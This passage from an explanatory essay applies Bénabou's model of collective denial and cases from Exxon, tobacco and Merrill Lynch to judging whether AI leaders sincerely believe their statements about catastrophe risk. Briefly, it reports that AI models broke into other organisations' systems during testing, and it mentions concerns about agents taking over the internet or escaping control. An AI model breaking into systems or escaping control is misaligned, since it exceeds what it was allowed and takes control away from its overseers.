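Buying a house also doesn't show what a manager thought of the riskiest loans. Some people who created mortgage investments called them garbage in emails that later came out in lawsuits. They could have meant it and still expected house prices across the country to keep rising.

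Random assignment would separate these explanations, as it did for the debaters, but bankers don't enter the mortgage business at random. The next best evidence would come from following the same bankers before and after they joined.

### How denial spreads through a group

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, explains how a whole firm could talk itself into a false belief. In his model, people enjoy looking forward to good things and suffer from dreading bad ones. When bad news arrives, a person can accept it, or he can ignore it and go on hoping. Hope is pleasant, but it leads him to make worse decisions. In its simplest form,

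gain from denial = s × (payoff he hopes for − payoff he would expect if he faced the facts) − cost of the worse decision,

where s is how much each unit of expected payoff affects how he feels while he waits.

Suppose five partners share a project that has an 80% chance of being sound. Each decides whether to keep working on it, which takes effort worth 1. If the project is sound, each partner's work adds 2 to every partner's final payoff, including his own. If it is flawed, his work takes 2 from everyone. The partners feel a quarter of any expected payoff in advance, so s is 0.25.

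Now they all learn that the project is flawed. The table shows what one partner gets, counting his feelings.

| | He faces the facts | He denies them |
|---|---|---|
| The other four face the facts | 0 | −0.5 |
| The other four deny them | −10 | −9.5 |

If the other four face the facts, they stop working. A partner who also stops ends up with 0. If he denies the news and keeps working alone, he spends 1 on effort and loses 2, but he enjoys hoping for 10, which is worth 2.5 to him. He ends up with −0.5, so he is better off facing the facts.

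If the other four are in denial, he loses 8 from their work whatever he does. Facing that adds 2 of dread, for a total of −10. If he joins them, he spends 1 and loses 10, but he can hope, though less than before. He knows that people in this firm ignore bad news, so he learns nothing from the absence of bad news and falls back on the original 80%. He then expects 6, which is worth 1.5 in comfort, and his total is −9.5.

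Other people's denial makes the truth more painful for a person without making his own mistake any more harmful. The gap between hope and reality widens from 10 to 14, which is enough to make him deny the truth too. Two outcomes are stable: either everyone faces the facts and gets 0, or everyone denies them and gets −9.5. Bénabou calls this mutually assured delusion.

Denial doesn't spread in this way if other people's optimism helps. Suppose a sports team is losing, but each player's extra effort still helps the others. If a player's team-mates refuse to admit that they are losing, they keep trying, so he has less to dread and finds it easier to admit it himself.

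Denial tends to spread from leaders to staff. In the example, if one boss caused the whole loss of 8, the boss's denial would push an employee into denial too. The employee's beliefs would have little effect on the boss, who has much less to lose from an employee working too hard.

Once denial has taken hold, a critic who convinces only one partner makes that partner slightly worse off. If she convinces all five before they do the work, she saves them from a payoff of −9.5. Afterwards, the money is gone and she can only take away their hope, so they have a reason not to listen. Bénabou therefore argues that groups should protect dissenters before any bad news arrives, for example through rules on whistleblowing.

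The housing study is consistent with this model but does not test it. Managers at the worst-hit firms made the worst investments in their own homes, as they might if colleagues had reinforced each other's optimism, but those firms may also have hired more optimists. Bénabou describes a 2005 model by Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it, so a firm can be full of believers without anyone deceiving himself. When Bénabou wrote, no one had formally studied motivated belief across a whole firm or market, and his evidence came from individuals and case histories. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, for instance, employees held about 30% of the shares until its last day and lost their savings along with their jobs.

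### When insiders knew better

Other industries have reassured the public while people inside them knew better. Exxon's scientists, for example, knew roughly how much the planet would warm. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) examined every projection they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' publications from 1977 to 2003. The 16 projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Between 63% and 83% of Exxon's projections were consistent with later temperatures, depending on the method of comparison.

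The scientists passed this on to managers. In 1977 one of them, James Black, briefed the company's management committee with a graph that showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years. A 1982 briefing with Exxon's own projection circulated widely among managers.

The company's spokespeople took a different position. A 1988 internal memo set out a public affairs strategy of emphasising scientific uncertainty. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody yet understood climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions, and in 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent".

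These documents show what managers heard, which may differ from what they believed. Raymond could have agreed with the scientists and said otherwise, or he could have honestly distrusted their models. The 1988 memo is stronger evidence of insincerity because it treats doubt as a strategy, but it doesn't show what a chief executive thought 12 years later. Two of the three researchers have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, though anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

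It is harder to tell who believed what in the tobacco industry. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and the public relations executive John W. Hill set up a research committee in 1954 to publicize the views of people who doubted that smoking caused disease. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* (2023) reports that internal documents later showed the industry knew smoking was dangerous and nicotine addictive.

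Some of the tobacco industry's planners clearly didn't believe its public position. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large company based in Britain, which showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing didn't work. They promoted the agreements anyway, to keep governments from passing effective laws. But "the industry knew" is a claim about chemists, lawyers and chief executives over several decades. A spokesman who heard mainly from the sceptics his company paid for could have been sincere.

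At the investment bank Merrill Lynch, the analysts who formed the opinions also published them. Henry Blodget led its research on internet companies from 1999 to 2001, when the internet boom turned to bust. His team rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), and he never gave an internet company a 4 or a 5. The bank considered its analysts' help in winning investment banking business when it set their pay, and Blodget estimated that his team had worked on deals worth $115 million in revenue to the bank in a single year.

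The *Complaint* by the SEC, the US financial regulator, accused Henry Blodget of publishing fraudulent research and compared his reports with his private emails. In October 2000 he wrote to a colleague about InfoSpace, asking him or her to "rip this piece of junk off whatever list it's on". His bank rated InfoSpace a buy until December, by which time the shares had fallen from $140 to about $14. In January 2001 he began covering the advertising company GoTo, rating it neutral for the coming year and a buy for the longer term. When a client asked him the same day what was interesting about GoTo apart from banking fees, he replied "nothin". The *Final Judgment as to Defendant Henry McKelvey Blodget* (2003) records that he settled the case, giving up $2 million and paying a penalty of another $2 million.

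Even within this team, beliefs differed. Discussing InfoSpace with Blodget in July 2000, another analyst said, "I still believe in the story long-term." A junior analyst objected to a proposed rating for GoTo because ordinary customers were losing their retirement savings. Blodget seems to have been more hopeful at first about LifeMinders, an online marketing company. When its shares fell to $4, he wrote that he was ashamed of having given it the benefit of the doubt. Less than three weeks later, he published another report recommending the stock.

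Cases like these can't show how common insincerity is. The documents became public because whistleblowers, journalists or lawyers looked for contradictions, and an analyst who believed his own ratings would have left none. Cheng and colleagues' sample is better evidence about the typical employee, since they drew many of the names at random and nobody had accused those people of anything.

### What keeps a convenient belief alive

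The analysts and the mortgage managers both earned more by being optimistic, but the analysts got clearer feedback. A share price that falls from $140 to $14 in a year is hard to explain away. By late 2000 Blodget had changed his mind about several companies, although his published ratings didn't yet reflect this. The mortgage managers saw house prices rise year after year, so for most of the boom their mistake looked like good judgement.

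Slow feedback alone isn't enough to create a false belief. Exxon's scientists had to wait decades to learn whether their projections were right, but they didn't drift towards the answer that suited the company. They often worked with academics and published in journals where outsiders could criticise them. They also had no obvious reason to be optimistic, since their job was to make projections while others spoke for the company.

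Ambiguous evidence makes denial easier because a person has less to ignore. Exxon's projections had a margin of error of about 21%, so people could honestly disagree about how fast the planet would warm. But anyone who wanted to believe it might not warm at all had to reject the models altogether, as Raymond and Tillerson did in public.

A large personal stake can encourage either accuracy or denial. Cheng and colleagues studied homes because people have a strong reason to judge correctly when they are spending their own money. In Bénabou's model, a large stake encourages denial if the owner can't get out. Suppose one of the five partners could leave when the bad news came and escape the losses that the other four caused. Facing the facts would then bring him 0 instead of −10, and he would have no reason to deny them. A manager deciding whether to buy a second home can walk away, but his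 job and his unsold shares tie him to the firm. They may therefore give him a stronger reason to misjudge the housing market than the home purchase gives him to judge it accurately.

### How far this applies to AI developers

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who build advanced AI come to believe in its safety because the belief is profitable. Bénabou predicts that collective denial is most likely in ventures with a new and complex technology, a good chance of large profits and a small chance of disaster. He doesn't discuss AI, but his description fits an AI company well if the chance of disaster really is small.

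Developers get fast feedback about their products. If a chief executive promises that the next model will write better software, customers can judge within weeks. Developers get much slower feedback about the risk of catastrophe, and until one happens, the evidence favours low estimates. A developer could therefore learn to be realistic about what its models can do while staying too optimistic about its ability to control them. Smaller accidents and safety tests provide some earlier evidence, but people can read a narrow escape as proof of danger or as proof that the safeguards work.

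The evidence about AI catastrophe is also more ambiguous than Exxon's evidence about warming. Exxon's scientists could calculate warming from known physics, and their results agreed closely with those of outside scientists. AI experts have no comparable method for estimating the risk of catastrophe, so someone who wants to believe the risk is low can find a serious researcher who agrees.

Many AI staff also have shares, careers and friendships at stake in the industry, and the possible rewards are enormous, which makes hope more attractive. In the example of the five partners, if a sound project would bring each of them 20 instead of 10, a partner would choose denial even when the other four faced the facts, because hoping for 20 would be worth 5 to him and he would still lose only 3 from the bad decision.

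Being able to leave may help a developer's staff less than it helps employees elsewhere. An employee who fears that his company will go bankrupt can sell his shares and find another job. If he fears a global catastrophe, resigning doesn't protect him, because his former colleagues and their competitors will carry on. His position is like that of the partner whose colleagues are in denial, and by Bénabou's logic a reckless rival could push a developer's staff into denial in the same way. Bénabou gives global warming as an example of a problem that makes people depend on each other's judgement in this way.

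Denial is far from universal in the AI industry, though. Some AI leaders publicly give high estimates of the risk, and the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 had colleagues who shared his fears. People can accept that AI is dangerous and still deceive themselves about their part in it, for example by believing that their company makes the race safer. If the most worried employees keep resigning, those who remain will be more optimistic on average, even if none of them has changed their mind.

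## Telling what AI leaders believe from what they say

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower AI development, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the industry its chips, put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. Their disagreement about the danger doesn't mean that any of them is insincere.

Suppose the evidence justifies putting catastrophe risk at 10%. (Nobody knows the right figure.) The table shows four kinds of leader.

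| | Believes | Says |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere and calibrated | 10% | 10% |
| Sincere but motivated | 1% | 1% |
| Strategic reassurance | 10% | 1% |
| Strategic alarm | 10% | 25% |

The motivated leader is honest, but the benefit of believing in a low risk has shaped her view. Motives can also lead a leader to believe the risk is high. Someone who founded a company to make AI safe has a reason to think AI is dangerous, because the company would have less of a purpose if it weren't.

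Outsiders see only what AI leaders say. A good test might reveal what a leader believes, but even her diary wouldn't show whether she was calibrated, since nobody knows the true risk. The best available clue is whether her view changes with the evidence or with what she stands to gain.

### What each test can show

A test of sincerity is useful only if sincere and insincere leaders would behave differently. Suppose an observer thinks a reassuring leader is equally likely to be either. By Bayes' rule, a statement that 90% of sincere leaders and 80% of insincere ones would make raises the chance that the leader is sincere only to 53%. A statement that 30% of sincere leaders and 5% of insincere ones would make raises it to 86%.

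Consistency across audiences and years is the easiest thing to check. A leader who tells investors that the risk is negligible and safety researchers that it is grave is probably misleading someone. But a careful bluffer is consistent too, and a leader whose statements change over the years may have honestly changed her mind because the facts changed. Consistency also means little if every audience wants to hear the same thing.

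Statements against the speaker's interest are better evidence of what the speaker believes, as when a chipmaker tells customers to buy fewer chips. But an observer has to know what the speaker's interest is. It isn't obvious whether a warning about AI helps or hurts the company that gives it, because the warning can bring regulation or advertise a powerful product.

Private emails showed that the analyst Henry Blodget was recommending shares he considered junk. But such documents usually become public through lawsuits, and each side publishes the ones that help its case. Leaders also know that lawyers may read what they write. Amodei writes long memos to his staff and speaks to them twice a month, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), but the memos are hardly private because they go to more than a thousand people.

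Sworn testimony adds a penalty for lying. But to convict a witness of lying about an opinion, a prosecutor has to prove what the witness really thought, and a witness can often avoid lying by answering a narrower question than the one asked.

What the mortgage managers did with their own money was good evidence of their beliefs, because their home purchases suggested that they hadn't foreseen the crash. There is no similarly good test of whether an AI leader fears extinction. Selling a house doesn't protect anyone from extinction, and a worried leader may stay in his job because he thinks he can make the technology safer.

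Someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win. They can instead take the money now and repay more later if everyone is still alive. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 on such terms, and Yudkowsky owes him $200 plus inflation if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Suppose two people could otherwise borrow or lend at 5% a year, so that $100 grows to $122 in four years. Someone who sees no danger should lend $100 for any repayment above $122, and someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction in that time should be willing to promise up to $135. A bet this small reveals little about a billionaire's beliefs, because the publicity is worth more to them than the money at stake.

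Anonymous surveys of staff avoid some of these problems, because one employee's answer won't affect a share price. But they show what the staff think, and the chief executive may think something else.

### When an insincere opinion breaks the law

The question of sincerity also arises in American law. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for untrue statements of important facts in its offering documents, even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The government later sued Omnicare over alleged kickbacks, and investors sued over the statement.

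In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion it states, or if the statement includes a false fact. It can also be liable for leaving out facts about how it reached the opinion, if a reasonable investor would have assumed something different. The Court's example was a company that says it believes it is obeying the law but has never asked a lawyer. But a company doesn't have to disclose every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement.

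Suppose an AI developer writes in its prospectus that it believes its safeguards will keep its models under control. If serious testing led it to that belief, it has a good defence even if a model later escapes. But the statement could be misleading if the developer did no testing or its own safety team had concluded the opposite. The rule about omissions therefore covers some self-deception, because a founder who sincerely believes in her safeguards only because she never tested them can still be liable.

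The Omnicare case concerned offering documents, not interviews. Courts have applied the same reasoning to other statements in fraud cases, but investors in those cases generally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. The law also does little to discourage exaggerated warnings in a prospectus.

### Jensen Huang

On 14 September 2026, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Huang advised AI firms to slow down or pause if they thought they were "out of control", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*. CBS News then released part of an interview in which he gave his 0% figure. Dina (2026) argued in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that he had hardened his position. The headline dates the earlier remark to August, but Huang made it at the September summit,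 so the two remarks were only about four days apart.

The remarks are consistent, because a company can lose control of a system without the world ending. Huang's advice applied to a company that had lost control of its work, while his 0% was a forecast about the whole world up to 2030. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing, according to ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Huang drew a similar distinction at the summit, saying that a loss of control inside one company would be serious but wouldn't show that AI itself was uncontrollable, according to 황's *젠슨 황, 트럼프와 공개 통화⋯"AI 늦추는 전략은 잘못"* (2026).

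Dina has a stronger point about speed, because Huang also told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can. But he added "not faster than we should" in the same interview, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). That qualification leaves room for a pause, but it also makes the advice too vague to test.

The 0% is harder to reconcile with Huang's other statements. He has complained that people who put numbers on the chance of extinction have no scientific basis for them, an objection that also applies to his own 0%. In an earlier interview that TechSpot described, he said nobody really knew how AI would affect our lives, and he didn't directly answer a question about Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity. In September he argued that developers test models before release and that earlier forecasts, such as AI quickly replacing radiologists,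 had failed. These are reasons to doubt the alarming estimates, but they don't justify certainty that there is no risk. He may have meant only that the risk is too small to worry about.

Huang's general position was steady throughout 2026. In January he said that chief executives who warned about AI were "advocating for themselves" (*Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*, Slashdot, 2026). In May he accused some of them of having a "God complex" (Ma, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, 2026), and in July he told Axios that the idea that AI would end humanity was "complete nonsense" (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). But Nvidia profits if investors, voters and politicians all believe him, so he had no reason to change his position.

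Jensen Huang said little against his own interest. On the phone in front of the audience, he agreed with President Trump, who had called AI's dangers a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). At the same event he praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, which was generous but didn't commit Nvidia to anything.

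Huang has consistently rejected forecasts of extinction for most of a year, with more certainty than he once showed. There seems to be no public evidence that he privately thinks otherwise. His statements fit sincere belief, motivated belief and strategic reassurance about equally well.

### Sam Altman

Altman's emphasis has changed much more than Huang's.

| | What Altman said | His position at the time |
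|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Ran a startup investor; OpenAI didn't exist yet |
| May 2023 | His worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world; AI needed a licensing agency | Ran the best-known AI company as lawmakers considered new rules |
| May 2025 | Requiring government approval would be "disastrous" | Needed enormous data centres, under a government that disliked regulation |
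| June 2025 | AI will bring abundance, if developers first solve the problem of aligning it with what people want | The same |
| September 2026 | Development should be slower than it could be | Preparing to sell shares during a public scare |

Altman's warning in his 2015 blog post is good evidence of what he believed then, because he had little to sell. An email he sent Musk that year, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, supports this. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that almost certainly nobody could. He therefore thought it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Musk shared this fear and soon helped to fund OpenAI, so even this private email may have been partly a pitch.

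Altman's sworn testimony to the Senate in 2023 shows how a witness can avoid the main issue. A senator read him the 2015 sentence, suggested he might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman mentioned significant harm to the world only when a senator pressed him, and he still didn't mention extinction. Two weeks later he signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

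The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records both that signature and his 2025 testimony against government approval. Altman reversed his position on licensing between 2023 and 2025, but a person can fear a technology and still think licences would make it worse. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, mostly describes benefits.

Altman's return to warnings in September 2026 has two good explanations. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers in July, which could have sincerely alarmed him. Public fear was also rising, and OpenAI might have preferred to look responsible because it was about to sell shares. Altman has clearly treated catastrophe as a real possibility for over a decade, and he has tended to talk about it as much as suited his circumstances. The record doesn't show whether his private estimate of the risk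 fell in 2025 and rose again, or stayed the same.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei was working on AI safety long before Anthropic had anything to sell. He wrote an influential paper on the subject with Paul Christiano and others in 2016, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Anthropic began in 2021. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that in September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, a figure he had given before.

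In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) sets out the risks of powerful AI but rejects the idea that doom is inevitable and criticises people who think about the subject in a quasi-religious way. Someone who only wanted to frighten people would have less reason to write that, though moderate warnings can also be more persuasive.

In September 2026 he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. A forecast with a date is usually easier to check than a probability of doom, but this one is still hard to check because he can say that the safeguards worked if nothing has happened by September 2027.

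The main evidence against him is that Anthropic keeps building AI. Olson (2026), in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, criticises the company for clinging to its safety mission while making ever more powerful agents. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company has been losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

In Gan's model, one lab nearly stopping alone lowers the chance of catastrophe far less than all three labs stopping together. A leader who believed this could keep building until the others agreed to stop and still be sincere in asking everyone to slow down. But the belief is also very convenient for someone whose company is worth more than a trillion dollars, and even more so if he thinks his own company is the safest.

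The share listing is a weak test of what Amodei believes, because investors bought the shares despite the warnings. A better test would be whether Anthropic slows down once its rivals verifiably do. Amodei has proposed independent safety evaluators and international cooperation, but until an agreement exists, nobody can tell whether he would keep to it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with some bold stands that required substantial sacrifices, but finds other decisions deeply disappointing. Given his long record, Amodei probably does think the danger is large. That record doesn't settle whether his case for continuing to build is sound or just comfortable to believe, or whether the company's approaching stock market listing affected when he called for a slowdown.

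### Elon Musk

In 2014 Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, and in September 2023 he told senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero. He has since put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). These statements are consistent, but almost any belief about the risk would fit "above zero".

Emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that he was also worried in private. In 2016 he told OpenAI's founders that Google's AI lab DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won. His fear looks real, but it was partly about who would control the technology. In 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company, co-founder Ilya Sutskever objected that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over the technology. Both sides chose which emails to publish during the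 lawsuit, so the full correspondence might give a different impression.

Musk's actions fit his warnings less well. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI. A pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) found that xAI didn't publicly share information about extreme risks.

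The record supports the view that Musk has long thought AI could be catastrophic. It doesn't show that this belief has held him back from building AI, and it doesn't establish whether he wanted the 2023 pause for safety, for his new company, or for both.

### Whether alarm is a sales pitch

Huang has made the most prominent accusation that people raise alarm about AI for strategic reasons. On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). In the CBS interview he said that the people predicting the end of the world must have "ulterior reasons", but also that he didn't know their motives. He suggested that they wanted relief from existing laws.

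The same suspicion applies to Nvidia. On 28 September it launched a system for keeping AI agents under control and said the system could have stopped the July break-in by OpenAI's models. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips if AI development continues at full speed, but that security against rogue agents would need chips too.

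Serazio (2026) makes a more careful version of the charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, arguing that a technology that could wipe out civilisation will seem able to handle work emails, so the warnings help to sell it whether or not anyone intends them to. The warnings may have that effect, but a true and sincere warning could have it too, so the effect isn't evidence of what the speaker believes.

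When Coxon resigned, he wrote that the warnings were not a marketing stunt and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had answered an earlier attack from Huang by saying that Amodei wanted a national transparency standard that would also bind Anthropic. This only partly answers the attack, because a large company can usually afford to follow rules that a small competitor can't.

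Huang's point about existing laws has some support from Mowshowitz, a critic who takes the danger seriously. Mowshowitz examined a leaked draft bill from Anthropic and thought it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

A better reply is that Musk, Altman and Amodei all raised the subject before they had AI products to advertise. A company that only wanted to advertise how powerful its models are could also warn about them without asking for slower progress, which threatens its own sales. But calling for a slowdown can carry little risk if the speaker expects nobody to act on it. In the two-developer race described earlier, a developer could also gain slightly by appearing more cautious to its rival than it was.

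### What the staff say and do

Employees' warnings are harder to dismiss as sales talk when the employees also resign. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and another safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. These departures attracted much less public attention than Coxon's, according to Fortune (2026). Resigning from a company shortly before it lists its shares can be expensive, depending on how much stock the employee can keep.

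Some who stayed agree with those who left. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Christiano warned of a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon as he announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. So we can't tell how much danger a person sees from their leaving or joining a developer alone.

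About 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government to build the tools to pace automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The signers are too numerous to dismiss as a few eccentrics, but they aren't a random sample, because colleagues who saw no danger had no reason to write a letter.

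Anthropic has surveyed its staff more broadly, and *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers with those of American adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), puts the numbers at 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August, before Coxon resigned.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
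| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The survey covered what AI can do, how much time it saves and what it may do to jobs. None of its key findings is about whether staff trust what their leaders say or about the chance of catastrophe. Someone can believe AI will soon win Nobel prizes without believing it will kill anyone. The survey does suggest that Anthropic's claims about the power of its technology reflect what its employees think. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and many employees profit if others expect it too.

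An outside organisation could ask staff about catastrophe in a way that protects each of them. Each employee would toss a coin in private before responding to the statement "I think there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone". Those who get heads say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so nobody can tell what a particular yes means. If 60% of all employees say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin, and the other 10% came from the half who answered truthfully, so about one employee in five agrees. With 1,334 answers, the margin of error on that estimate would be about five percentage points.
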